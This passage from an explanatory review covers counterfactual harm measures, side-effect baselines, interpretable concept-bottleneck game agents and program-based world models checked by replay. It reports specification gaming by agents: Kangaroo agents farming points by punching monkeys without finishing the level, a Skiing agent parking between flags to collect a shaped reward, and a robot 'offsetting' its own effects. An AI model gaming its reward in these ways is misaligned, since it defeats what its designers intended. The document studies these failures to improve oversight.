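| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The 10 per cent are patients who would have recovered untreated (0.5) and are allergic (0.2). In general,

> harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

and the agent maximizes utility minus λ times harm. With survival worth 1 and λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. An agent that looks only at recovery rates is indifferent between them.

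A designer could get the same ranking by penalizing deaths under treatment 2 more heavily. Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of fix cannot work everywhere. Two environments can have identical outcome statistics for every action and still differ in who would have survived untreated. An objective based on outcomes alone ranks the actions the same way in both, so an agent trained on it can choose a needlessly harmful action in one of them, even after retraining. The theorem does not show that such environments are common. In a model fitted to trial data for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced harm by 90 per cent and benefit by only 2 per cent.

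*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea by estimating the counterfactual harm for each data point, subtracting a penalty from the recorded outcome and training on the adjusted data. In simulations, this reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar definition to bound how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause.

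A simple comparison with the default can miss harm. Suppose the robot knocks over the glass one second before the cat would have. The glass would have broken anyway, so the comparison finds no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this by holding some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the cat didn't touch the glass, the glass would have survived without the robot's blow, so the robot caused the breakage. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of utility and an alternative action would have caused a better outcome. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by excluding the causal path through the second culprit's behaviour, which here is the cat's.

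The verdict can also depend on which options the model contains. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its rules assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react, so it steers into a fence without alerting him, and he is injured. If the model's only alternative is to carry on, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse. Bob says that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third option and his claim is true, preventing the collision no longer justifies the injury, because the car could have avoided both.

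### When the graph or the data fall short

All of these methods start from a causal graph, which may be wrong. If a designer leaves out the arrow from posts to influenced opinions, the test finds no path and clears the recommender. Everitt and colleagues reply that many causal relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective. That covers the arrow from clicks to reward, which the designer wrote, but not the effect of posts on opinions, which is a fact about people. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly expects agents in practice to work from the assumptions in a given diagram, without access to the full causal model.

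Even a correct graph may not determine the answer to a counterfactual question. In the kitchen, trials would show that fast pulls break 30 per cent of glasses and slow pulls 10 per cent. Slow pulls might break only glasses that would also break under a fast pull, as the model above assumes, or only glasses that would survive one. The probability that a slow pull would have spared a glass broken by a fast one is 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. More trials wouldn't show which case is true, because nobody can pull the same drawer both ways at the same moment.

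Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm consistent with the trial data. A treatment can't kill a larger share of patients than would survive untreated (0.5) or than die when treated (0.2), so the bound is 0.2 for both treatments. Using this bound keeps the agent within its limit on harm. But with λ = 2, each treatment scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and giving no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent withholds a drug that never hurts anyone. The agent needs information about the allergy to tell the treatments apart.

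Path-specific objectives have the same difficulty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt concede that experiments can't in general identify path-specific effects over more than one time step. They reply that a simulator can supply the missing counterfactuals, and that even a poor estimate of the natural value removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. This is a good answer for incentives but a weaker one for harm, because a simulator that is wrong about glasses gives the wrong penalty.

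Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to the concept itself. They imagine three ways of managing tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 4 for five sixths of patients, 1 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 5 for half, 2 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

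At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches when a change helps at least as many patients as it harms could move from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which is 3.5 for all three options.

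The circle depends on counting patients without regard to how much each gains or loses, and on changing the baseline at every comparison. Richens's measure with one fixed default gives each treatment a single score, so it can't produce a circle. Average utility can't distinguish the treatment that kills allergic patients from the one that kills nobody. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers Dawid and Senn's harsher charge that counterfactual decision-making is "dangerously misguided". It argues that statisticians shouldn't dictate what decision-makers may care about, and gives axioms under which preferences that depend on counterfactuals are coherent, though coherence doesn't make the counterfactuals easier to estimate.

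### Compared with what?

Doing nothing can cause harm, even though it is the obvious default action. A car may leave the road if its driver does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that when inaction is the default, an agent is not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have caused. "Following the road" would be a better default for the car, but it is hard to define a similar default for every task.

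The moment when the inaction begins also matters. Comparing the kitchen with its starting state penalizes the robot for changes it didn't make, so it might clear away a cup the user has just put down. Comparing it with a kitchen where the robot never acted avoids this, but can lead to what *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) calls offsetting, where the robot opens the drawer, collects its reward and shuts the drawer again. Many designers therefore compare against what would happen if the agent did nothing from the present moment on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this stepwise baseline. But some offsetting is good. A robot that has moved the glass to the edge to reach the drawer ought to move it back, and the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. *Avoiding Side Effects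 By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests allowing offsetting and relying on the task reward to protect effects that are part of the task, such as the open drawer.

Beckers and colleagues object to any use of default actions. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them can't be counted as doing harm, even when the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug, because the doctor's action is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, like the control group in a trial, and should suit the question. The default should be no drug when the question is whether the drug hurt the patient, and the standard treatment when the question is whether a doctor did harm by withholding it. Richens and colleagues add that a numerical version of the rival definition counts treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients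 who die on it would have survived on treatment 2.

Default utilities are just as open to dispute. In the United States a waiter who gets no tip may count as harmed, but not in a country where nobody expects tips. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows people exactly what they disagree about. But somebody still has to supply the default utility before the agent can act. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly argues that work using influence diagrams to study whether agents accept being shut down has limited practical use because it assumes an explicit baseline of human utility.

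The kitchen robot's user must also choose a default. If the default is to stand still and leave the glass intact, a fast pull has an expected harm of 0.3 glasses and a slow pull 0.1. If the default is a slow pull, the expected harms are 0.2 and 0, so the robot receives no penalty for a glass that breaks during a slow pull.

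## What can an inspector learn from an agent that sees objects and relations?

A causal graph of a kitchen helps an inspector only if its variables track the state of the kitchen and the agent uses them as the graph shows. Atari video games are convenient for checking both conditions because they contain few objects and researchers can alter a game to test an explanation they got from inspecting an agent.

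*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) examines in detail agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which every number stands for something a person can name, such as an object's position, and the rest of the system works only from those numbers. Earlier researchers had mostly used bottlenecks to classify images. Playing a game also requires information about relations between objects, so a SCoBot has two bottlenecks in a row.

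### From objects to a decision tree

In Pong, the first bottleneck lists the player's paddle, the enemy's paddle and the ball, with the current and previous coordinates, size and colour of each. Fixed formulas then turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between the player and the ball, or the ball's velocity. These relations form the second bottleneck.

An action selector maps the relations to a joystick movement. It starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A separate algorithm then fits a decision tree that imitates the network. Each branch of the tree compares one number with a threshold, so a person can follow the path to any decision. In Skiing, where the player steers between pairs of flags, one path led to "right" for the sensible reason that the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

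Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames each and with three random seeds. They compared them with deep agents, which used a convolutional network to choose actions directly from pixels. The SCoBots scored about as well on four games and somewhat better on the other five. However, deep agents can score higher than they did in this comparison. In Kangaroo, they averaged 790 points against 4,050 for the SCoBots, but the same kind of deep agent reached 13,297 on an older version of the game with different settings.

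### Following the wrong paddle

The SCoBot's decision tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, even though the obvious way to play is to move the paddle to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues then examined the enemy's paddle and found that the game makes it follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the enemy's paddle the more reliable guide.

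To test this explanation, they made the enemy invisible but left it playing. The scores of the SCoBot and the deep agents all fell to the level of random play. Neither kind of agent had shown signs of a problem in the original game. Researchers often check deep agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. They showed that the enemy's paddle mattered, but not that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

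Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the enemy from the list of objects. The resulting SCoBot could play both the original game and the version with the invisible enemy.

Making the enemy invisible would have exposed the deep agents' fault even without a decision tree, but the tree suggested trying that change out of the many possible ones. A person still had to decide that the agent should follow the ball rather than the enemy. Pruning concepts can also remove useful ones. In Boxing, SCoBots scored 97.1 with all their concepts and 69.0 after people removed the ones they considered unimportant.

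*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice. Its algorithm keeps a concept if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. The algorithm recovered hand-picked sets of concepts and matched or exceeded their performance. Pong would be a hard case for this criterion. While the enemy follows the ball, the agent can choose its actions from the position of either one, so the training data give little reason to keep the ball rather than the enemy.

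### Rewards written over the same objects

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top platform and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. The unguided SCoBots averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. One agent's tree showed it punching on the bottom floor.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, given for moving left on even-numbered platforms, right on odd-numbered ones, and upwards. The new agents completed the level every time. The rule is short and easy to check, though it depends on the layout of this level. It doesn't require a readable agent, since anyone with the objects' coordinates could use the same reward to train a deep agent. The result is therefore evidence that structure helps people state goals, which is separate from the evidence that it helps them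 understand decisions.

A reward defined by named relations between objects can still be wrong. The game Skiing rewards passing between flags only at the end of a run, so agents struggle to learn which movements earned the reward. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based only on the horizontal distances to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them and collect it there. After they added a reward for speed, their agents, called SCoBots, covered about 83 per cent of the gap between random play and the human score. Without the extra rewards, the SCoBots had done worse than random play.

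### Objects without the game's memory

Unlike robots, the SCoBots got object positions directly from the game's memory, through a tool called OCAtari, so the first bottleneck was almost always right.

Delfosse and colleagues imitated a weaker detector by leaving out objects 5 per cent of the time and adding random errors to their positions, typically of a few pixels. Performance held up in every game except Kangaroo, but they ran this test on the neural-network version of the agents, not on the decision trees. The trees might have done worse, because a tree compares one number at a time, while a network can combine several inputs to make up for a bad one.

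Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory reader with a detector that learned to find objects in the images without labels. They also replaced the tree with a set of if-then rules. These are the average scores of the best rule-based agents:

| | Objects from game memory | Objects from learned detector |
|---|---|---|
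| Pong | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing | 91.2 | 51.8 |

In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, so Grandien and colleagues did not expect an agent that relied on it to work. They describe this as a drawback of dividing an agent into stages, because errors in one stage carry over to the next. An inspector would still see a well-formed list of objects, but with the skier in the wrong place.

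A list of objects and distances also leaves out the walls of a maze, which an agent needs to know about in MsPacman. A SCoBot has a structured state but no world model to plan with, so its results provide little evidence about whether people can understand an agent that searches through predictions.

### Simpler games and a causal model of Pong

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked across many games for shortcuts like the one in Pong. They trained agents on the original games and tested them on altered versions, most of which were easier. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of 15 altered games. A standard deep agent's score fell from 18 to −15 in a version of Pong where the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. In Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, its score fell from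 13,525 to 0.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score, about 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected them or other agents with object-based inputs. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops, so working from objects had removed some shortcuts but not others. One deep agent, IMPALA, still averaged above the human level on the altered games, although it lost more than half its score on most of the 15.

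Some of the robustness may come from discarding irrelevant information, even if what remains is not labelled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method that blanks out every pixel outside an object and gives the masked image to an ordinary convolutional network. This reduced the agent's reliance on the enemy's paddle in Pong without a symbolic state, though it would not give an inspector a tree to read.

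*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) supplies the world model that SCoBots lack. Its program searches the game's memory for equations that describe how each object moves. From about 8,000 steps of human play, the program correctly identified the variables for the ball's position and speed in Pong, but it wrongly inferred that the enemy's speed equals the ball's. In fact, the enemy moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The program selected the false equation because it is simpler and fits the vast majority of the recorded steps.

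The correlation that had misled the agents therefore also misled a program designed to find causes. An inspector could easily read the false equation, but a replay check would catch the error only on the few steps where the equation fails. Dillies and colleagues suggest letting the program change the ball's speed and check whether that directly changes the enemy's speed. They had made such changes by hand to check their models, but had not yet built them into the program.

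### Does a named concept mean what its name says?

In the original SCoBots, a fixed formula computes "vertical distance between player and enemy" from coordinates in the game's memory, so the value is what its name describes, and training for reward cannot change that. In many other systems, a network learns to compute the concepts, often while the rest of the system is learning to use them. Training then determines what the numbers represent, even though the designer chooses their names.

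One possible fault is concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose the kitchen robot's network reports the probability that the middle drawer is shut. It might learn to output 0.95 when the glass is safely placed and 0.90 when the glass is near the edge. An inspector would read both values as "shut", but the action selector could apply a threshold of 0.93 and respond to the glass. The inspector would then see the drawer listed as the reason for a decision that depended on the glass. Removing the glass from the list of concepts wouldn't help. Passing on only "true" or "false" would prevent most of this leakage, but it would also hide real uncertainty. Training the detector separately, on labelled images, would avoid rewarding it for encoding the glass's position in the drawer's value.

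Another fault can occur even when every value is strictly true or false. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives correct answers that comply with its rules but assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs. In the paper's simplest example, a network identifies two pictured digits and passes them to a fixed rule that adds them. Its training data include the pictures and the correct sum, but no labels for the individual digits.

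Suppose there are two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network can call the 4 a 3 and the 5 a 6, since these also add up to 9. In fact any of ten pairs of digits would do for the first example and any of six for the second. That makes 60 ways to label the four digits with perfect accuracy, and only one of them is right. Further information narrows them down:

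| What the network learns from | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums and the products of the same pairs | 4 |
| The sums, the products and one labelled 4 | 2 |
| The sums, the products, one labelled 4 and one labelled 3 | 1 |

The products (20 and 6) rule out everything except swapping the digits within a pair. Labels on individual digits would rule out the swaps, but more sums and products of the same pairs would not, because addition and multiplication give the same result in either order. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, correct final answers alone cannot identify the right concepts. By the definition in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), a shortcut already fits the training data as well as any model can, so training for a better fit doesn't remove it.

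Marconato and colleagues give a more serious example with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network might report "red light" for both and never report a pedestrian. The car would always stop when it should, but it would give a nonexistent red light as the reason for some stops. Now suppose somebody adds a reasonable rule that, in an emergency, the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians. Because the network never reports a pedestrian, the car would drive at people in an emergency.

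The Pong fault was easier to find than a reasoning shortcut because the concepts were correct and the error was in the decision rule, where an inspector could read it. A reasoning shortcut applies a correct rule to wrong concepts. If a learned detector had reported the enemy's height as the ball's, the rule in the SCoBot's tree would have been to follow the ball, and an inspector would have approved it. Deleting the enemy from the list of objects would then have changed nothing. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists debugging and human intervention among the uses that suffer when the meaning of concepts is unclear.

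### Fixing the meaning of concepts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, as with the two digits above. Training on several tasks that share the same concepts also helps, as the products did. Requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts discourages it from merging pedestrians and red lights, because a merged concept doesn't specify which to draw, but it would not prevent a consistent swap. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares each input with a handful of labelled examples and reports significantly better concepts on digit puzzles and a real driving dataset. Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling.

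A vision-language model can supply the labels instead of a person. *ConceptTree* (2026) does this for robot manipulation, using the model during training to label whether each concept holds in an image. After training, the robot no longer needs that model and chooses among skills with a decision tree over the learned concepts. A person can read the tree to see why the robot chose a skill, but the concepts may reproduce the vision-language model's mistakes.

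*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) studies game-playing agents that learn what relations such as "left of" mean. An agent guided only by reward could learn "left" and "right" with their meanings swapped. Shindo and colleagues therefore have a language model write a rough definition of each relation as code, and penalise the agent for departing from it. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the best of these agents scored 3,625, close to the 3,683 scored by agents with expert-written relations. Agents that used the same language model's definitions unchanged scored 910.

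Performance in Kangaroo improved as the learned relations moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of these changes made sense, since being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform, and in Skiing "left of the flag" has to apply before the skier reaches the flag. But some relations became wrong while the agents still earned reasonable scores. "Left of ladder" was sometimes true of a ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it earned so much reward. These errors typically appeared when the penalty was too weak, so a designer has to let the agent adapt a concept without losing its meaning.

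Shindo and colleagues found the errors by plotting where on the screen each relation was true. This method is practical when a relation depends on only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects. A relation that a robot computes from camera images cannot be plotted this way, so an inspector would have to check it against labelled images, including images of situations that were not in the robot's training.

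## How are world models written as programs, and how well can people check them?

People can check a learned relation such as "left of ladder" by looking at the cases where it holds. If the world model is a program, a computer can also run a replay check on it. Language models now write such programs well enough to finish unfamiliar games with them. Researchers have done far less work on how well people can find mistakes in these programs.

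### From a guess to a plan

Much of the recent work uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each public game has six to ten levels and appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most seven actions, gets no instructions, and must discover what the actions do and what finishes a level. In one game, LS20, the player carries a symbol, changes it to match a target and takes it to a goal before running out of energy. Yellow stations refill the energy.

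Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness for such games. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools and carries out its actions. In Schema, the language model writes a program that predicts the game. Part of a program for LS20, much simplified, might look like this:

```
def step(state, action):
    cell = next_cell(state.player, action)
    if cell in state.walls:
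        return state
    state.player = cell
    state.energy -= 1
    if cell in state.stations:
        state.energy = FULL
    return state
```

Walls block the player, each move costs a unit of energy, and a station restores all of it. The agent also writes the grounding code, which turns coloured cells into a player, walls and stations. At each step the whole program P takes its own memory z, the current grid o and an action a, and returns a predicted grid and an updated memory:

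> (next o, next z) = P(z, o, a)

The agent then runs a replay check, in which the harness feeds the recorded actions to the program and lists every step where the prediction differs from the record. In one level of LS20, 138 of 139 steps matched. The program had no rule for a marker that changes colours, so at the remaining step it predicted that the player's key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The agent added a rule and ran the new program on all 139 steps again, in case the change had broken an earlier prediction. Learning from counterexamples in this way comes from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, an older technique for writing programs automatically.

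Once the program fits, the agent can search it for a plan. It writes a target predicate, such as "level completed", and picks a search method. In the same level of LS20, a search that tried shorter plans before longer ones found a 15-step route after visiting 795 distinct states, without taking any actions in the real game.

The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. As soon as the two differ, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the agent. The program here is a world model, but some other researchers use a program as the policy itself.

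### How the method developed

WorldCoder (2024) was an early system of this kind. Its language model wrote a simulator as a Python program, with functions for transitions and rewards, that ran without further calls to the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with agents that ask a language model to imagine the result of every action. WorldCoder revised the program when experience contradicted it. It also favoured programs in which some plan would earn a reward, which gave the agent a reason to test them.

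*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) worked from recorded experience and used a tree search to choose which versions of a program to extend, improve or repair. It predicted that the approach would lead to fast, interpretable agents, but it demonstrated only modelling and planning, not whether people could interpret the results.

Planning with a program can be much faster than planning with a language model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that looked three steps ahead in a verified program scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment, and planned a whole episode in 0.03 seconds. When a language model predicted the next states instead, looking two steps ahead took 86 seconds and the planner scored 0, while random actions scored 3.8. Some of that failure may come from replies that the software could not parse and treated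 as "nothing changes".

PoE-World (2025) replaced the single program with many short ones and combined their predictions. *One Life to Learn* used a similar structure for a survival game in which zombies and other characters move partly at random. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode, without rewards. Each law has a precondition and an effect, so a law about zombies applies only when there is a zombie and predicts only what the zombie does. When several laws bear on the same fact, the model multiplies their predictions:

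> p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ · p₂(outcome)^θ₂ · …

The weights θ depend on how well each law has predicted so far. Suppose one law gives the zombie a 0.8 chance of stepping towards the player and a 0.2 chance of stepping away, while another gives 0.5 to each. If both weights are 1, the combined chance of a step towards the player is 0.8. Lowering the first law's weight to 0.5 reduces that chance to 0.67, and at a weight of 0 the law has no effect. OneLife modelled 16 of 23 scenarios better than a strong baseline. However, it received the complete state of the game as a list of objects, so it did not need to do any grounding.

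Most of these earlier systems called the language model at fixed points in a procedure. In 2026 systems, the agent usually decides when to experiment, revise the program or plan, and it also writes the grounding code. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built one of the first for ARC-AGI-3. It uses a replay check, a plan executor that stops at the first wrong prediction, and repeated requests to simplify the code. Others include OPINE-World, which looks for kinds of object missing from its program. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lets an agent submit up to 100 moves from inside its Python session, along with an optional prediction function that the system checks as it plays. A version whose only recorded change was this interface scored 5.65 on hidden games, up from 5.14.

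### How much does the program help?

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. Suppose an agent completes the first k of a game's L levels and uses a_l actions on level l, where the baseline for first-time human players is h_l. Its score is the smaller of these two fractions, where the sum runs over the completed levels:

> (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)
>
> Σ l · min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

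Later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level gets a quarter of the credit for that level. In a game of six levels, an agent that matches the human on the first four, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth scores (10 + 5/4)/21, or 54 per cent.

On the 25 public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, the company's ordinary programming harness, and 99.2 per cent in Schema. In Schema it finished all 25 games, compared with 14 in Claude Code, and used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4 to 86.1 per cent. Zeng and colleagues then changed or removed one part of Schema at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

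| Version of Schema | RHAE (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 |
| No replay check | 62.3 |
| No search | 59.2 |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8 |
| No stop at the first wrong prediction | 52.4 |

The recorded games show how each part helped. In a puzzle about fitting pieces together, the agent with a program listed the possible arrangements and finished a level in 279 actions. The agent with prose kept revisiting how the pieces connect and took 1,219. In another game, an agent without the replay check changed its program to handle the current level and didn't notice that its predictions for the first level now matched only 1 of 16 steps, down from all 16. Accurate predictions did not guarantee an efficient route. An agent without search entered a level of LS20 with a program that matched all 252 recorded steps, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, against 65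 for the full system.

These averages may be unstable. In the main evaluation, Opus 4.8's scores on the same ten games average 84.8 per cent, 12 points above the full system's score in this comparison. The comparison's limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the gap, because in the main evaluation no game took more than 956 actions to reach its last completed level. Chance may therefore account for much of the differences in the table, although all four reduced versions scored at least 10 points below the full system.

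Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took his own system apart and found smaller effects. The simplest version kept a text description of the game. The next also had to maintain a program, the third received regular requests to simplify it, and the last added fixed interfaces and a replay check. These are their RHAE scores on the 25 public games:

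| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The checked program scored highest in every row, though in one row it led by less than a point. Requiring a program but not checking it lowered the score in three of the four rows. Every version scored more than 35 points higher in the bottom row than in the top row, while the best and worst versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points.

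With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 public levels in 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 96.0 per cent, against 98.8 for the version with a checked program, and used less than a third as much computation by Rodionov's measure. Rodionov cautions that GPT-5.6 came out after the games and might have been trained on them, though Zeng and colleagues list its training data as ending in February 2026, the month before the games were released.

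The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rodionov's text agents could still write and run throwaway scripts, so he compared agents that kept a program with agents that didn't. He also didn't tell any agents in the main study to stop at the first wrong prediction, and removing that rule hurt performance the most in Schema.

Other results suggest that memory matters a great deal, whatever form it takes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6's improvement to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and letting it condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent on games outside the public set, using a standard harness that carries forward only the model's notes. Zeng and colleagues list a score of 99.9 for the same model with a harness adapted to its provider, and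 Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter. Frieder's competition agent records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, but *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) concludes that no single component explains the agent's results.

A capable agent can therefore win these games without leaving a program that people can inspect. People who want one for auditing may have to ask for it and accept the use of more computation. In Rodionov's last comparison, getting one took more than three times the computation for 3 points of RHAE.

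### What passing a replay check shows

The LS20 program shown earlier contains a mistake. In the real game each station works only once, so the program needs another line after the refill:

```
        state.stations.remove(cell)
```

Schema's agent made this mistake in a run where Zeng and colleagues had turned off the stop at the first wrong prediction. It committed to 43 actions that relied on going back to a used station. The first action exposed the error. When the player stepped off a station, the program predicted that the station would still be there, but the grid showed bare floor. The agent still carried out the other 42 actions, and the player ran out of energy.

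A record that ends with the player still standing on its first station fits both versions of the program, so replaying it can't distinguish them. A person reading the code could notice that nothing removes a station and suggest a one-step test. But the code looks the same whether the agent has confirmed that stations are reusable or has never considered the alternative. An auditor would need to see which recorded steps support each line.

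A puzzle from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, shows how many programs can fit one record. The agent had to work out which strings of the letters a to d the game accepts. After the game accepted "a", it guessed that strings must end in a. The rejection of "ba" ruled that out, and the acceptance of "ac" ruled out its next guess, that strings must start and end in a. It settled on this rule:

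```
s.count('a') > s.count('b')
```

The rule fitted all twelve strings the agent had tried and then classified eight new ones correctly. However, the twelve strings also fitted the rule "more a's than b's, and at most three letters", because the only longer string among them was "abba". This longer rule would have misclassified "bdcaaa" in the quiz, and the agent avoided that mistake only because it preferred the shorter rule.

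Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, works out how often a replay check misses something rare. If an event occurs in a fraction r of recordings, and the recordings are independent, the chance that none of N recordings contains it is

> (1 − r)^N

If one pull in 100 breaks a glass, there is a 13 per cent chance that 200 recorded pulls include no broken glass. In that case, a program in which glasses never break would pass with no errors.

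The planner can turn a small omission like this into a large failure. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a cart can collect a small reward on its left, while a wall blocks the way to a larger one on its right. When the recordings contained no collision with the wall, the language model wrote a program without a wall, the program passed the check, and the planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode. A planner with the true model goes left. The planner searches for the best outcome the program allows, and because the program wrongly made the larger reward reachable, that search led to the one place where the program was wrong. The check's provable guarantee covered about 2 per cent of the situations for which the planner queried the program.

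More data of the same kind may not help. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) gives a hand-built example in which a function for inferring a game's state passed all 8,156 checks, but a player that relied on it lost every game. The paper recommends testing a model on the situations its planner visits, or by letting it play. It also finds that completing the written rules works better than giving the language model more examples to learn from.

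*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by setting some recordings aside for validation. Its system uses a program's failures to repair it, but accepts a repair only if it lowers the error on the validation recordings, which makes it harder for a program to succeed by memorising. Both sets of recordings can still miss the same cases, such as a pull speed that nobody tried.

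### Continuous motion, chance and hidden objects

The ARC-AGI-3 replay checks require every cell of a predicted grid to match. Robots move continuously, so a check on them has to allow small errors, and a program can stay within the tolerance while getting the physics wrong. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, tested this on a simulated arm with two links. The fingertip's position depends on the angles of both joints, j₀ and j₁:

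> x = base + L₁ cos(j₀) + L₂ cos(j₀ + j₁)

Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods with three language models each. None of the 17 programs that loaded used a trigonometric function. The programs moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, which often fits single steps well but fails over longer sequences. Adjusting their numbers can't fix this because the equations are the wrong kind.

VisualPatchWorld therefore asks the language model for six programs with different kinds of equation, fits the numbers separately, and keeps the program that best predicts several steps of unseen recordings. With one of the language models, every run selected the equation above, and the fitted link lengths were within 3 per cent of the true 12 centimetres. This helps an auditor, who could check L₁ by measuring the link with a ruler.

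Even so, two runs found the same law, with almost the same numbers, but only one of the programs limited how far the elbow could bend. Its limit was 2.77 radians, close to the true limit of 2.79. The recordings rarely reached the limit, so leaving it out hardly changed the error on unseen recordings, but it let the planner choose angles that the arm cannot reach. Adding the limit to the program that lacked it raised its success rate to that of the true simulator, and removing it from the other cut the rate to 82.8 per cent. Someone who knows robot arms would probably spot a missing joint limit quickly, so reading the program could reveal a flaw that the error figures barely show.

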